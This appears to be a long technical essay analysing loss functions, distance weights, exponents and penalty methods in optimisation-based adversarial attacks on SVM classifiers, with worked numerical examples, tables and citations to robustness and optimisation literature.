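Attackers of neural networks still often prefer score differences to cross-entropy, but some of their reasons apply only when there are more than two classes. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses Carlini and Wagner's loss because it concentrates on the two likeliest classes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested a gradient-free attack, which tries random changes to an image, on the ResNet-50 classifier. Within 15,000 steps, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with the score difference and 85.0% with cross-entropy. Fixing one wrong class as the target early in the search raised the cross-entropy figure to 98.0%. Most of the gap therefore arose because the cross-entropy attack did not settle on one wrong class, a problem that cannot occur with a two-class SVM because there is only one wrong class.

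AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020, uses both cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio as losses. That ratio uses the scores of three classes, so it has no direct equivalent for a two-class SVM. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* returns to a difference of probabilities and reports stronger attacks than with a difference of logits, the reverse of Carlini and Wagner's ranking. The rankings probably differ because a distance-limited attack has no second term to balance, so the size of the gradient matters less.

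A small gradient can still round to zero. The gradient of the true-label logistic loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the score difference passes about 17, so the computed value of 1 − p is zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies such errors and looks for a scaling of the scores that keeps the computed gradient large. The attack hinge needs no such scaling because its slope does not depend on a probability.

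Hinge, logistic and cross-entropy losses are not good scales for comparing classifiers. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as their error under attack only if, for each label, it is constant over all correct answers and constant over all wrong ones. All three losses fail this condition. Measured by cross-entropy or score differences, a classifier that withstands every allowed attack can even look worse than one that fails against almost all of them. An attacker can use the hinge to guide the search for adversarial examples, but a report on an SVM's robustness should count flipped labels or measure distances.

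### The same choice in counterfactual explanations

People who explain automated decisions face nearly the same problem. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant which small change would have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by minimising

λ(f(x') − s)² + d(x, x'),

where s is the score they want and d is a distance. They raise λ until f(x') is close enough to s. A squared gap suits their definition, in which an explanation describes the changes that would have produced one particular score.

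*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, a method that replaces the squared gap with a hinge. A valid counterfactual only has to cross the classifier's threshold, usually a probability of 0.5. A squared or absolute gap from the ideal outcome of 1 keeps shrinking well past that threshold, which favors larger changes and gives the applicant advice that is harder to follow. The DiCE hinge is max(0, 1 − z f(x')), where f is the raw score and z is +1 or −1 for the *desired* class. It reaches zero at a score of 1 on the desired side, a probability of about 0.73. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses DiCE as a baseline.

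Setting the squared gap's target at the boundary, s = 0, creates the opposite problem. In the running example, minimising f² plus μ times the squared distance gives t = 25/(25 + μ), which is below 1 for every positive μ, so the input moves toward the boundary but never crosses it. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a locally linear model, the squared gap and Carlini and Wagner's hinge can give the same perturbation with suitable weights. It also gives a positive weight, ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), at which the squared gap is supposed to reach its target exactly. Here that weight is 25/24, so t = 0.96 and f = 0.2. But the paper's own solution for the perturbation reaches the target only as the weight goes to zero.

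### When stopping early is a mistake

The hinge loss gives no reward for moving a point further than necessary, which is an advantage in DiCE but can be a weakness in an attack. Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who does not have the trained classifier. This attacker collects similar data, labels them with the real classifier's answers if possible, and trains a substitute to attack. A point that only just crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the real classifier's boundary.

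Suppose the substitute is the running example, with b = −5, but the real classifier has b = 1. The real score is then 6 higher at every point. At (0.8, −0.6), where the attack hinge with κ = 1 reaches zero, the substitute gives −5 and the real classifier gives 1, so the attack fails. At (0.2, −1.4) the real score is −4 and the attack succeeds. No choice of μ makes the search go that far, because the hinge can't fall below zero and the extra distance only adds to the penalty. The raw decision function keeps falling, so minimizing it moves the search farther, up to whatever distance limit the attacker sets.

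An attacker who wants to keep the hinge can raise κ. Carlini and Wagner included κ partly for this purpose, and they fooled a distilled network with high-confidence adversarial examples built on an undefended one. In the example above, κ = 2 with a small enough μ would work. To choose κ well, the attacker needs some idea of how far the substitute's boundary is from the real one, which they may not have.

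Pushing an example deeper into the region the substitute misclassifies does not always make it more likely to fool the real classifier. Biggio and colleagues warn that little constrains the decision function far from the training data, so a very low score there is weak evidence about the real classifier. With an RBF or fidelity kernel, κ = 1 is usually out of reach, so the hinge seldom goes flat and the objection to it mostly disappears.

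## How does the distance weight trade misclassification against perturbation size?

For a linear SVM, the minimum of the objective has an exact formula. The best direction is straight towards the boundary, since sideways movement adds distance without changing f. If the input starts at distance D from the boundary and moves a distance t, its depth is t − D. With p = 1 the objective is then

max(0, κ + D − t) + μt².

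As long as the hinge is positive, moving slightly farther lowers it at a rate of 1 and raises the distance term at a rate of 2μt. The two rates are equal at t = 1/(2μ). If the input reaches depth κ before that, the hinge is already zero and moving on only adds distance. The minimum is therefore at

t = min(D + κ, 1/(2μ)).

The label flips only if t is greater than D. Since κ is positive, this happens exactly when μ < 1/(2D). Other exponents have other thresholds.

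The table gives the distance moved by three inputs when κ = 1.

| Distance weight μ | D = 0.2 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25, flipped | 0.25, not flipped | 0.25, not flipped |
| 0.4 | 1.2, flipped | 1.25, flipped | 1.25, not flipped |
| 0.24 | 1.2, flipped | 2, flipped | 2.08, flipped |

With μ = 0.4, the input at D = 0.2 moves about six times as far as it needs to. The input at D = 1 ends up 0.25 past the boundary, while the input at D = 2 moves the same distance and stops 0.75 short. Lowering μ to 0.24 flips all three labels, but the input at D = 1 now moves about twice as far as necessary. To keep every perturbation short, the attacker needs a separate weight for each input, just under 1/(2D), which is 2.5 for the first input, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third.

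With a smaller κ, one weight can work for all three inputs. At κ = 0.01 and μ = 0.2, they move 0.21, 1.01 and 2.01. Attackers of neural networks still have to search for a weight, though. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their attack, and *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attack's best c, which corresponds to 1/μ, ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ for images of handwritten digits, a factor of 65,536. Networks trained to resist attacks often needed a larger c, as the linear formula would suggest, since a larger D requires a smaller μ.

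The difficulty lies in the solver, because the distance term has little influence on the solver's path when c is large. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger perturbations.

### Searching for the weight

For a kernel SVM the attacker doesn't know D, so the usual method is bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of weights that could be right:

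1. Choose a starting μ.
2. Minimise the objective with this μ, starting from x.
3. If the label has flipped, take μ as the new lower bound, and keep the perturbation if it is the shortest successful one so far. If the label has not flipped, take μ as the new upper bound.
4. Once there are two bounds, try their midpoint. Until then, multiply μ by 10 after a success and divide it by 10 after a failure.
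5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the perturbation kept in step 3.

For the input at D = 1, with κ = 1 and a starting weight of 0.1, nine rounds go as follows.

| Round | μ | Distance moved | Flipped | Shortest success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | no | 2 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.909 | no | 2 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 1.538 | yes | 1.538 |
| 5 | 0.4375 | 1.143 | yes | 1.143 |
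| 6 | 0.4938 | 1.013 | yes | 1.013 |
| 7 | 0.5219 | 0.958 | no | 1.013 |
| 8 | 0.5078 | 0.985 | no | 1.013 |
| 9 | 0.5008 | 0.998 | no | 1.013 |

The search finds a perturbation whose length is within 1.3% of the shortest possible. The last three rounds fail, so an attacker who kept only the final round's result would not have an adversarial example.

Published versions usually search over c, so success lowers the weight and failure raises it. The pseudocode in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) starts with an upper bound of 10¹⁰, which in effect means that no attempt has succeeded yet, and takes midpoints only after the bound has dropped below 10⁹. *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021) checks for success after every gradient step, not just at the end of each round. A point that crosses the boundary midway then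 counts even if the solver later moves back. (That paper ranks successes by mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, instead of by distance.)

Searching over a weight goes back to the first work on adversarial examples for neural networks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy and colleagues minimised c‖δ‖ plus the loss. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and respects the limits on pixel values, and found c with a line search, a search over a single number. Their c multiplies the distance, so it corresponds to μ. The paper describes looking for the smallest c that works, which must be a slip, because lowering c makes success easier and the perturbation longer. Carlini and Wagner describe the same search as finding the c that gives the closest adversarial example, with bisection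 as one way to do it.

In their own attack, Carlini and Wagner put c on the misclassification term instead and search for the smallest c that succeeds. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the length of the one found at the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

Each round is a complete optimisation, so every added round increases the total computation. Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with three compute budgets on 1,000 images from each data set, and counted any wrong label as a success. The two small budgets used settings tuned separately for each data set.

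| Budget | Handwritten digits: success | Handwritten digits: mean length | ImageNet photographs: mean length | ImageNet: run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, 100 steps | 99.4% | 1.59 | 0.99 | 287 s |
| Four weights, 25 steps each | 100% | 1.74 | 1.58 | 379 s |
| Nine weights, up to 10,000 steps each | 100% | 1.40 | 0.47 | 127,756 s |

The full search over weights on ImageNet took over 35 hours and halved the mean perturbation length. With a limit of 100 steps, dividing the steps among four weights made the perturbations longer, because no single optimisation had time to finish. However, when each digit had to become the wrong digit that was hardest to reach, using four weights instead of one fixed weight raised the success rate from 31.7% to 69.9%.

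Montalbano and Banchi needed 8 minutes to compute each value of f on quantum hardware. At that rate, nine rounds of 1,000 evaluations would take 50 days.

### The weight as a Lagrange multiplier

Suppose the attacker sets a distance limit r and minimises the hinge subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ r². The method of Lagrange multipliers moves the constraint into the objective:

hinge(x + δ) + μ(‖δ‖² − r²).

Since r is fixed, the term −μr² does not affect which δ is best, and the remaining terms are the combined objective with p = 1. The multiplier μ is the rate at which the lowest achievable hinge falls as r² increases. For a linear SVM, the lowest hinge within distance r is κ + D − r, as long as this is positive. Its derivative with respect to r² is −1/(2r), so μ = 1/(2r).

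A weight of 0.4 therefore corresponds to a limit of 1.25 whatever D is, which is why the inputs at D = 1 and D = 2 moved equally far. A fixed μ sets the same distance limit for every input, and whether moving that far is enough to flip the label depends on the input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly explains that a given amount of weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of a network's weights, corresponds to some limit on their size.

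The attacker can instead minimise ‖δ‖² subject to a limit on the hinge. The multiplier is then c = 1/μ, the rate at which the squared distance grows as the hinge is lowered. At the boundary of a linear SVM this rate is 2D, so the attacker would have to know the distance that the attack is meant to find to set the weight correctly in advance.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that for convex problems, the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the weighted sum if the weights equal the multipliers. But they advise against fixed weights when a requirement is non-negotiable, because a weight sets the rate of exchange between two goals and only indirectly determines the level of each. In their example, finding an acceptable weight for a network that had to keep half of its parameters took seven complete training runs. Flipping the label is also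 a non-negotiable requirement. The input at D = 2 that stopped 0.75 short has a lower objective value than the original input, but it keeps the original label.

### Perturbations that no weight returns

Even an exhaustive search over weights can miss the perturbation the attacker wants. The lowest achievable hinge loss, plotted against squared distance, forms a trade-off curve. Minimising the weighted sum is like raising a straight line of slope −μ from below until it touches this curve. If the curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, changing the slope lets the line touch every point. Where the curve bulges upwards, the line touches the points on either side of the bulge but never the bulge itself. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometrical argument for why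 weighted sums reach all parts of a trade-off curve only if it is convex.

If the whole trade-off curve bulges upwards, varying the weight can reach only its two ends, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the goals are to minimize both cos x and sin x for x between 0 and π/2, which makes the trade-off curve a quarter circle. The best x is π/2 for any weight on sin x below 1 and 0 for any weight above 1, and no weight gives a value in between.

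For a linear SVM, the curve is κ + D minus the square root of the squared distance, until the hinge loss reaches zero. This curve is convex, so the problem doesn't arise. An RBF classifier's curve can have a bulge. One example is the earlier classifier with training points at 1 and −1, but with γ raised from 0.5 to 4. At this γ, each training point has little effect far from itself, so f is close to zero and changes slowly around the boundary at 0. The attack starts from x = 1, with κ = 1 and p = 1. These are the true minima of the objective.

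| μ | Distance moved | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | no |
| 0.26 | 0.78 | no |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1.93 | yes |

A distance just over 1 is enough to flip the label. But when μ falls below about 0.252, the solution jumps from a distance of 0.79, short of the boundary, to 1.81, where the depth is already 87% of the greatest possible. More rounds of bisection locate the jump more precisely, but the shortest label-flipping perturbation they can return is still about 80% longer than necessary.

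The rows before and after the jump belong to two separate local minima, one near the starting point and one near the opposite training point. Both change gradually as μ falls, and the jump occurs when the minimum near the opposite training point becomes the better of the two. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) reports the same structure in the design of load-bearing parts. Its trade-off curves consist of pieces from different local solutions, which can leave gaps and bulges that weighted sums miss.

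By a standard theorem, every efficient trade-off solves some problem with one goal as the objective and a limit on the other. In an attack, this means minimising the distance subject to a required depth. That depth must be achievable. In this example, the greatest depth is 0.71, so the problem has no solution if the required depth is 1, but it has one if the label only has to flip.

Much of the trouble here comes from the target depth. With κ = 1, the hinge never reaches zero in this example, so moving deeper keeps lowering it long after the label has flipped. With κ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the minimum is at a distance of 1.05. The hinge now reaches zero almost as soon as the input crosses the boundary, so the trade-off curve ends just past the boundary, with the desired point at its end, where a line can touch it. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism because these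 penalties apply only while a requirement is violated. For the same reason, Carlini and Wagner's statement that some c makes the weighted sum agree with the constrained problem is much safer for their hinge, with κ = 0, than for one with κ = 1.

### When a smaller weight makes the attack fail

Bisection assumes that if one weight flips the label, every smaller weight does too. This is true if the solver always finds the global minimum. Let a and b be two weights with a < b, and let each have its own best point, with hinge term H and squared distance q. Neither point can beat the other under the other's weight, so

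H_a + a q_a ≤ H_b + a q_b and H_b + b q_b ≤ H_a + b q_a.

Adding the two inequalities gives (b − a)(q_b − q_a) ≤ 0, so the smaller weight never gives a shorter perturbation. By the first inequality, it also never gives a larger hinge term, so if the point for b is past the boundary, the point for a is too.

The first step of this argument doesn't hold for a solver that finds only local minima. Suppose an objective has two local minima, a flipped point with a hinge of 0.6 and a squared distance of 2, and an unflipped point with a hinge of 1.1 and a squared distance of 1. (Their positions would shift a little with μ, which this example ignores.) The flipped point has the lower objective at μ = 0.3, 1.2 against 1.4, and its advantage grows at μ = 0.2, 1.0 against 1.3. But changing μ also changes the gradient at every step, which changes the solver's path. The solver may therefore reach the flipped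 point at μ = 0.3 and the unflipped one at μ = 0.2.

Degrave and Korshunova's 2021 blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* describes this interaction for gradient descent in general. When the trade-off curve has bulges, the weight and the starting point together determine which part of the curve the solver reaches, and a slight change of weight can lead the solver to another part even from the same starting point.

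A failure during bisection is therefore weak evidence that the weight is too large. If the solver fails at μ = 0.3, the search moves to smaller weights and never tries 0.4, which might have succeeded with a shorter perturbation. The attacker can keep the shortest successful perturbation found so far, but the search still misses any shorter ones at the weights it skipped. Montalbano and Banchi expect to find only local optima of their objective, and they adjust μ and the exponent by trial and error. Whatever the procedure, the length of the best perturbation found is only an upper bound on the minimum length, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes for gradient-based minimum-norm attacks in general.

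### How the right weight depends on scale

The threshold 1/(2D) holds for a linear SVM because moving one unit towards the boundary adds exactly one unit of depth. With a kernel, the gain in depth per unit of movement is some other number, s = ‖∇f‖/‖w‖, which varies from place to place. If s is roughly constant between the input and the boundary, the minimum is at t = s/(2μ), unless the input reaches depth κ first, and the label flips when

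μ < s/(2D).

Different changes of scale therefore call for different corrections. In the earlier RBF example, where pixel values become 255 times larger, D grows by a factor of 255 and s shrinks by the same factor, so the attacker divides μ by 255². A linear SVM retrained on the rescaled pixels, with C adjusted to match, still has s = 1, so only D changes and the attacker divides μ by 255. To get the same adversarial image, the attacker must also raise κ from 1 to 255, because depth and distance are in the same units.

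Rescaling the kernel affects only s. Multiplying it by 4, as in the earlier example, doubles every depth, so s and the threshold for μ double too. An attacker who then doubles both μ and κ gets the same adversarial example as before.

The appropriate μ also depends on image resolution. Montalbano and Banchi's images have 16 × 16 pixels. Replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones quadruples the squared distance for the same visible change. If the classifier responds to the picture in the same way, μ must then be a quarter as large to keep the same trade-off. Dividing the squared distance by the number of pixels removes the need for this correction, but not for the others.

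For RBF and fidelity kernels, the attacker can at least limit the length of the perturbation in advance. The signed distance from the plane in feature space can change by at most √2 under these kernels, so with p = 1 the hinge can fall by at most √2. At the global minimum, the distance term cannot cost more than the hinge has saved, which gives

‖δ‖² ≤ √2/μ.

The perturbation's length is at most 0.84 with μ = 2 and at most 1.68 with μ = 0.5. An attacker who prefers a length of at most 1 can start the bisection at μ = 1.41 and lower μ only if that fails. Montalbano and Banchi used weights between 0.5 and 2 for their images, but these limits do not apply to their perturbations because they used p = 3.

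## What does the exponent on the hinge change?

With p = 1, the hinge term falls at the same rate all the way from the starting point to depth κ. Any other exponent makes the rate depend on how large the hinge still is. For a linear SVM and an input at distance D from the boundary, a move of length t towards the boundary gives the objective

(κ + D − t)^p + μt²,

until the hinge reaches zero at t = D + κ. Moving slightly farther lowers the hinge term at a rate of p(κ + D − t)^(p−1) and raises the distance term at a rate of 2μt. At the boundary these rates are pκ^(p−1) and 2μD. If p is at least 1, the objective is convex in t and has only one minimum. That minimum lies past the boundary exactly when the hinge term is still falling faster there than the distance term is rising:

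μ < pκ^(p−1)/(2D).

For p = 1, the threshold is 1/(2D). In the running example, where D = 1 and κ = 1, the thresholds for p = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The table gives the distance moved.

| Distance weight μ | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2, flipped | 1.90, flipped | 1.76, flipped |
| 0.25 | 2, flipped | 1.6, flipped | 1.5, flipped |
| 0.5 | 1, on the boundary | 1.33, flipped | 1.33, flipped |
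| 1 | 0.5, not flipped | 1, on the boundary | 1.13, flipped |
| 2 | 0.25, not flipped | 0.67, not flipped | 0.90, not flipped |

With κ = 1, the hinge is above 1 on the original side of the boundary and below 1 on the other side. A power greater than 1 enlarges values above 1 and shrinks those below. At the start, where the hinge is 2, the hinge term falls at rates of 1, 4 and 12 for p = 1, 2 and 3. The rates are 1, 2 and 3 at the boundary, and 1, 0.2 and 0.03 at depth 0.9. A larger exponent therefore pushes harder before the boundary and eases off past it, though the rate for p = 3 stays above the rate for p = 2 until depth 1/3. At μ = 0.5, the minima for both exponents lie at that depth.

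The exponent also changes what μ controls. For p = 1, μ sets a distance limit that is the same for every input. For p = 2, the minimum is at t = (κ + D)/(1 + μ), so each input travels a fraction 1/(1 + μ) of the way to the target depth. Inputs that start farther from the target therefore move farther, as these distances for μ = 0.4 and κ = 1 show.

| Exponent | D = 0.2 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
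| p = 1 | 1.2, flipped | 1.25, flipped | 1.25, not flipped |
| p = 2 | 0.86, flipped | 1.43, flipped | 2.14, flipped |
| p = 3 | 0.75, flipped | 1.39, flipped | 2.23, flipped |

An attacker who wants to use a single weight for many inputs does better here with p = 2 or 3. But the threshold is proportional to 1/D for every exponent, so finding the shortest perturbation still requires a separate search for each input.

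### Small target depths

This advantage depends on κ. These are the thresholds for μ when D = 1.

| Target depth κ | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

With p = 1, a small κ lets the same weight work for inputs at different distances. With p = 3, the same κ makes the attack fail at almost any ordinary weight, because the hinge is tiny near the boundary and its cube is far smaller. Even reducing κ from 1 to 0.66, the margin of the small RBF classifier, cuts the threshold for p = 3 by more than half. An attacker who changes κ when p is above 1 therefore has to choose μ again.

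When κ = 0 and p > 1, the hinge term's slope falls to zero at the boundary while the distance term is still rising, so the input stops short of the boundary for every positive μ. When κ = 0 and p = 1, the input lands exactly on the boundary for any μ up to 1/(2D), and a tiny positive κ moves it past.

### Exact and quadratic penalties

The difference between p = 1 and p = 2 is well known in optimisation, where a penalty method replaces a constraint with a term that penalises violations. Dividing the attack objective by μ puts it in the usual form, ‖δ‖² + c[hinge]^p with c = 1/μ. A penalty is exact if minimising this objective with some finite c solves the constrained problem.

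Whether a penalty is exact depends on how the distance and the penalty change just short of the boundary. With κ = 0, pulling the input back from the boundary by a small distance r reduces the squared distance by 2Dr − r² and adds a penalty of cr^p. If p = 1, the added penalty is at least as large as the reduction once c is at least 2D, so pulling back never lowers the total. If p = 2, the penalty shrinks much faster than the reduction as r decreases, so a small enough r always lowers the total. At D = 1 and c = 100, pulling back by 0.01 reduces the squared distance by 0.0199 and adds a penalty of only 0.01. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, proves the general result that a penalty is locally exact if and only if the fall in the objective, divided by the rise in the penalty, stays bounded as the point nears the solution from outside the constraint.

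The threshold 2D is the Lagrange multiplier for reaching the boundary. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, states the corresponding theorem for several constraints, which is that the penalty on unsquared violations is exact for any weight above the largest multiplier. One of its examples minimises x₁ + x₂ on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 2, where the solution is (−1, −1). Any weight above 0.5 on the unsquared violation gives this point, while a quadratic penalty with weight 1 gives roughly (−1.1, −1.1).

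The quadratic penalty has a systematic error. For an equality constraint, the chapter gives the remaining violation as about the multiplier divided by the penalty weight, and the attack has the same error. With κ = 0 and p = 2, the input stops short by μD/(1 + μ), or roughly μD when μ is small. With p = 3, the shortfall is roughly √(2μD/3), so μ must be a quarter as large to halve it. At D = 1 and μ = 0.01, the input stops 0.01 short with p = 2 and 0.08 short with p = 3.

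Lowering μ further makes the p = 2 objective more ill-conditioned. Its curvature is 2 + 2μ along w but only 2μ perpendicular to w, a ratio of 101 at μ = 0.01, so gradient methods progress slowly. Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, identifies this ill-conditioning as one of the main numerical drawbacks of smooth penalties.

### The price of the corner

An exact penalty generally needs a corner. A smooth penalty term has zero gradient wherever the constraint holds, because the term is at its minimum there, so the gradient of the original objective would also have to be zero at the solution. In the attack, that gradient has length 2D at the nearest boundary point, so it is zero only if the input already lies on the boundary.

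A plain gradient search has trouble settling at a corner. Suppose D = 1, κ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and p = 1, so that the minimum is at t = 1.01. The objective falls at a rate of 0.8 just before this point and rises at 0.2 just after it. With a step size of 0.1, the search keeps jumping back and forth across the corner, between 0.99 and 1.09, and the points below t = 1 have not crossed the boundary. The attacker can shrink the steps or keep the successful point with the smallest t. With κ = 1, the corner is far enough past the boundary that the jumping doesn't affect the label.

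Some solvers handle the corner directly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) attacks neural networks with PyGRANSO, a solver that only needs functions to be differentiable almost everywhere. It minimises μ times the objective plus the unsquared constraint violations, and lowers μ automatically during the search. When the objective is the distance, this is essentially the attack with p = 1. The solver stops once the violation falls below a tolerance, which Liang and colleagues set to 0.01 in their tests of the stopping rule, so the attacker must still check the label of the final point.

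Another option is to smooth the hinge's corner. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) analyses a penalty that is quadratic for small violations and linear for larger ones. A finite weight, a constant multiple of the exact penalty's threshold, brings the violation below a chosen ε, though the penalty does not reach the constrained solution exactly. For the attack, the hinge term can be h²/(2ε) when the hinge h is below ε, and h − ε/2 above. Setting κ = ε gives this term a slope of 1 at the decision boundary. The label of a linear SVM's input then flips whenever μ < 1/(2D), as with p = 1, but the objective has no corner.

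With p = 2, the attacker can also correct the shortfall by setting a positive κ, which aims past the boundary. The input lands exactly on the boundary when κ = μD. D is unknown for a kernel SVM, but the attacker can approach the right κ without changing μ by repeating the search, each time setting κ to the value of the hinge where the last search stopped. With D = 1, μ = 0.5 and a starting κ of 0, successive searches end 0.667, 0.889, 0.963 and 0.988 from the original input, so the shortfall drops by two thirds each time. A slightly larger κ then moves the input across the boundary.

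This procedure is the augmented Lagrangian method in different notation, where 2κ/μ estimates the multiplier 2D. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) found the standard version too slow for attacking neural networks, so they update the multiplier at every gradient step rather than after each search.

### Exponents below 1

When p < 1, the slope of the hinge term grows without limit as the hinge approaches zero. For any positive c, a small enough step back from the target therefore raises the weighted hinge term by more than it lowers the distance penalty. *An exact lower order penalty function and its smoothing in nonlinear programming* (2004) proves that, under a standard second-order condition, a strict local solution of the constrained problem is also a strict local minimum of the penalised problem for any positive penalty weight.

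A gradient search may never get near the minimum where the label has flipped. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.5, D = 1 and κ = 1, the objective is √(2 − t) + 0.5t² up to t = 2. It has two local minima. The lower one, with value 1.34, is near t = 0.39, where the label has not flipped. The other, with value 2, is at t = 2, where it has. Between them the objective rises to 2.13 at t = 1.93, so a gradient search that starts at x stops at 0.39. The SVM here is linear, so the extra minimum comes from the exponent alone and not from a kernel.

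When μ is below about 0.325, t = 2 is the better minimum. However, a search from x stops short of the boundary until μ drops below 0.25, so for weights between 0.25 and about 0.325, the best point flips the label but the search fails to find it. The near minimum disappears only when μ is below 0.23.

Exponents below 1 are still used in general optimisation. *A Multi-objective Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm Based on Low-order Smooth Penalty Function* (2025) smooths such a penalty first, because it is not differentiable where the violation reaches zero. This smoothing would not remove the attack's unwanted minimum at 0.39, because it changes the function mainly near zero violation and the hinge at that minimum is about 1.6.

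### Kernels and the choice of p = 3

For a kernel SVM, a unit of movement adds s = ‖∇f‖/‖w‖ of depth. If f is roughly linear between x and the boundary, the hinge is κ + s(D − t) and the threshold becomes

μ < psκ^(p−1)/(2D).

The attacker can estimate both quantities at x, using |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ for D. The estimate can be much too high or much too low, as happens with two of the earlier classifiers when p = 3 and κ = 1.

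| Classifier and starting point | Threshold estimated at x | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Circular boundary, from (2, 0) | 5.66 | 2.12 |
| Two-point RBF with γ = 0.5, from 1 | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The first classifier's gradient halves on the way to the boundary, so the estimate is too optimistic. The RBF attack starts near a peak of f, and the gradient rises from 0.31 there to 1.40 at the boundary. In both cases the formula is correct if s and D are the true values at the boundary, but the attacker doesn't know those values until the attack reaches it.

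Montalbano and Banchi used p = 3 and weights μ from 0.5 to 2 for the images in their appendix, but they don't explain the choice of exponent. A more plausible benefit than avoiding a corner is the stronger push before the boundary. In the RBF example, p = 3 flips the label at μ = 0.5 but not at μ = 2, while p = 1 fails over the whole range because its threshold is 0.46. With the circular boundary, p = 3 succeeds over the whole range and p = 1 only up to 0.71. Avoiding a corner is an unlikely benefit because, with κ = 1 and a fidelity kernel, the hinge seldom reaches zero, so even with p = 1 the objective has no corner in the region inputs can reach.

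The linear thresholds cannot show whether a given weight should have worked on the preprint's images. For a linear SVM with κ = 1 and p = 3, a weight of 0.5 flips any input with D below 3. In a fidelity kernel's feature space, however, an input's distance d from the plane is at most √2 if any input lies on the other side, however large D is. If s is constant along the path to the boundary, then s = d/D and the threshold is 3d/(2D²), which falls with the square of D. At d = 0.7, a weight of 0.5 works only for D below about 1.45. The preprint reports neither d nor D for its images.

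A larger exponent can also shorten the jumps that curved boundaries cause. For the RBF classifier with γ = 4, the jump is from 0.79 to 1.81 with p = 1, and from 0.88 to 1.58 with p = 3, at a weight of about 0.47. The shortest successful perturbation is then about 58% longer than necessary instead of 80%. With p = 12 the jump disappears, and a suitable weight can make the input stop just past the boundary. But the factor p[hinge]^(p−1), which multiplies the slope of the hinge, is then about 360 times larger at the start than at the boundary, so a step size that is safe at the start makes progress very slow near the end.

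Cubing the hinge also raises the earlier limit on the perturbation's length for RBF and fidelity kernels. With κ = 1, the hinge term can fall by up to 13.1 instead of √2, so the limit rises from 0.84 to 2.56 at μ = 2, and from 1.68 to 5.11 at μ = 0.5.

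## Why does the search stop at points that do not fool the classifier?

A search can end on the original side of the boundary for three reasons. The weight μ may be so large that the objective's minimum is on that side. The search may settle in a local minimum even though a point across the boundary, farther from the start, has a lower value. Or the gradient of f may be so close to zero that the search hardly moves. The remedies differ, so an attacker needs to know which problem occurred.

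### One classifier, three failures

Take the earlier RBF SVM with training points at 1 and −1, now with γ = 1 and C = 1. With b = 0, its decision function is

f(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²).

This function has a peak near 1, a trough near −1 and its boundary at 0. Let the attack start at x = 2, with κ = 1, p = 1 and μ = 0.1, and take ‖w‖ as 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. (The true value is 1.40, and using it would have the same effect as raising μ to 0.14.) Since f never falls as low as −1, the hinge never reaches zero, and the objective is

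g(x') = 1 + f(x') + 0.1(x' − 2)².

| x' | f(x') | g(x') | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0.04 | 1.10 | local minimum, not flipped |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.37 | start |
| 0.94 | 0.97 | 2.09 | top of the hill |
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | boundary |
| −0.79 | −0.91 | 0.86 | global minimum, flipped |

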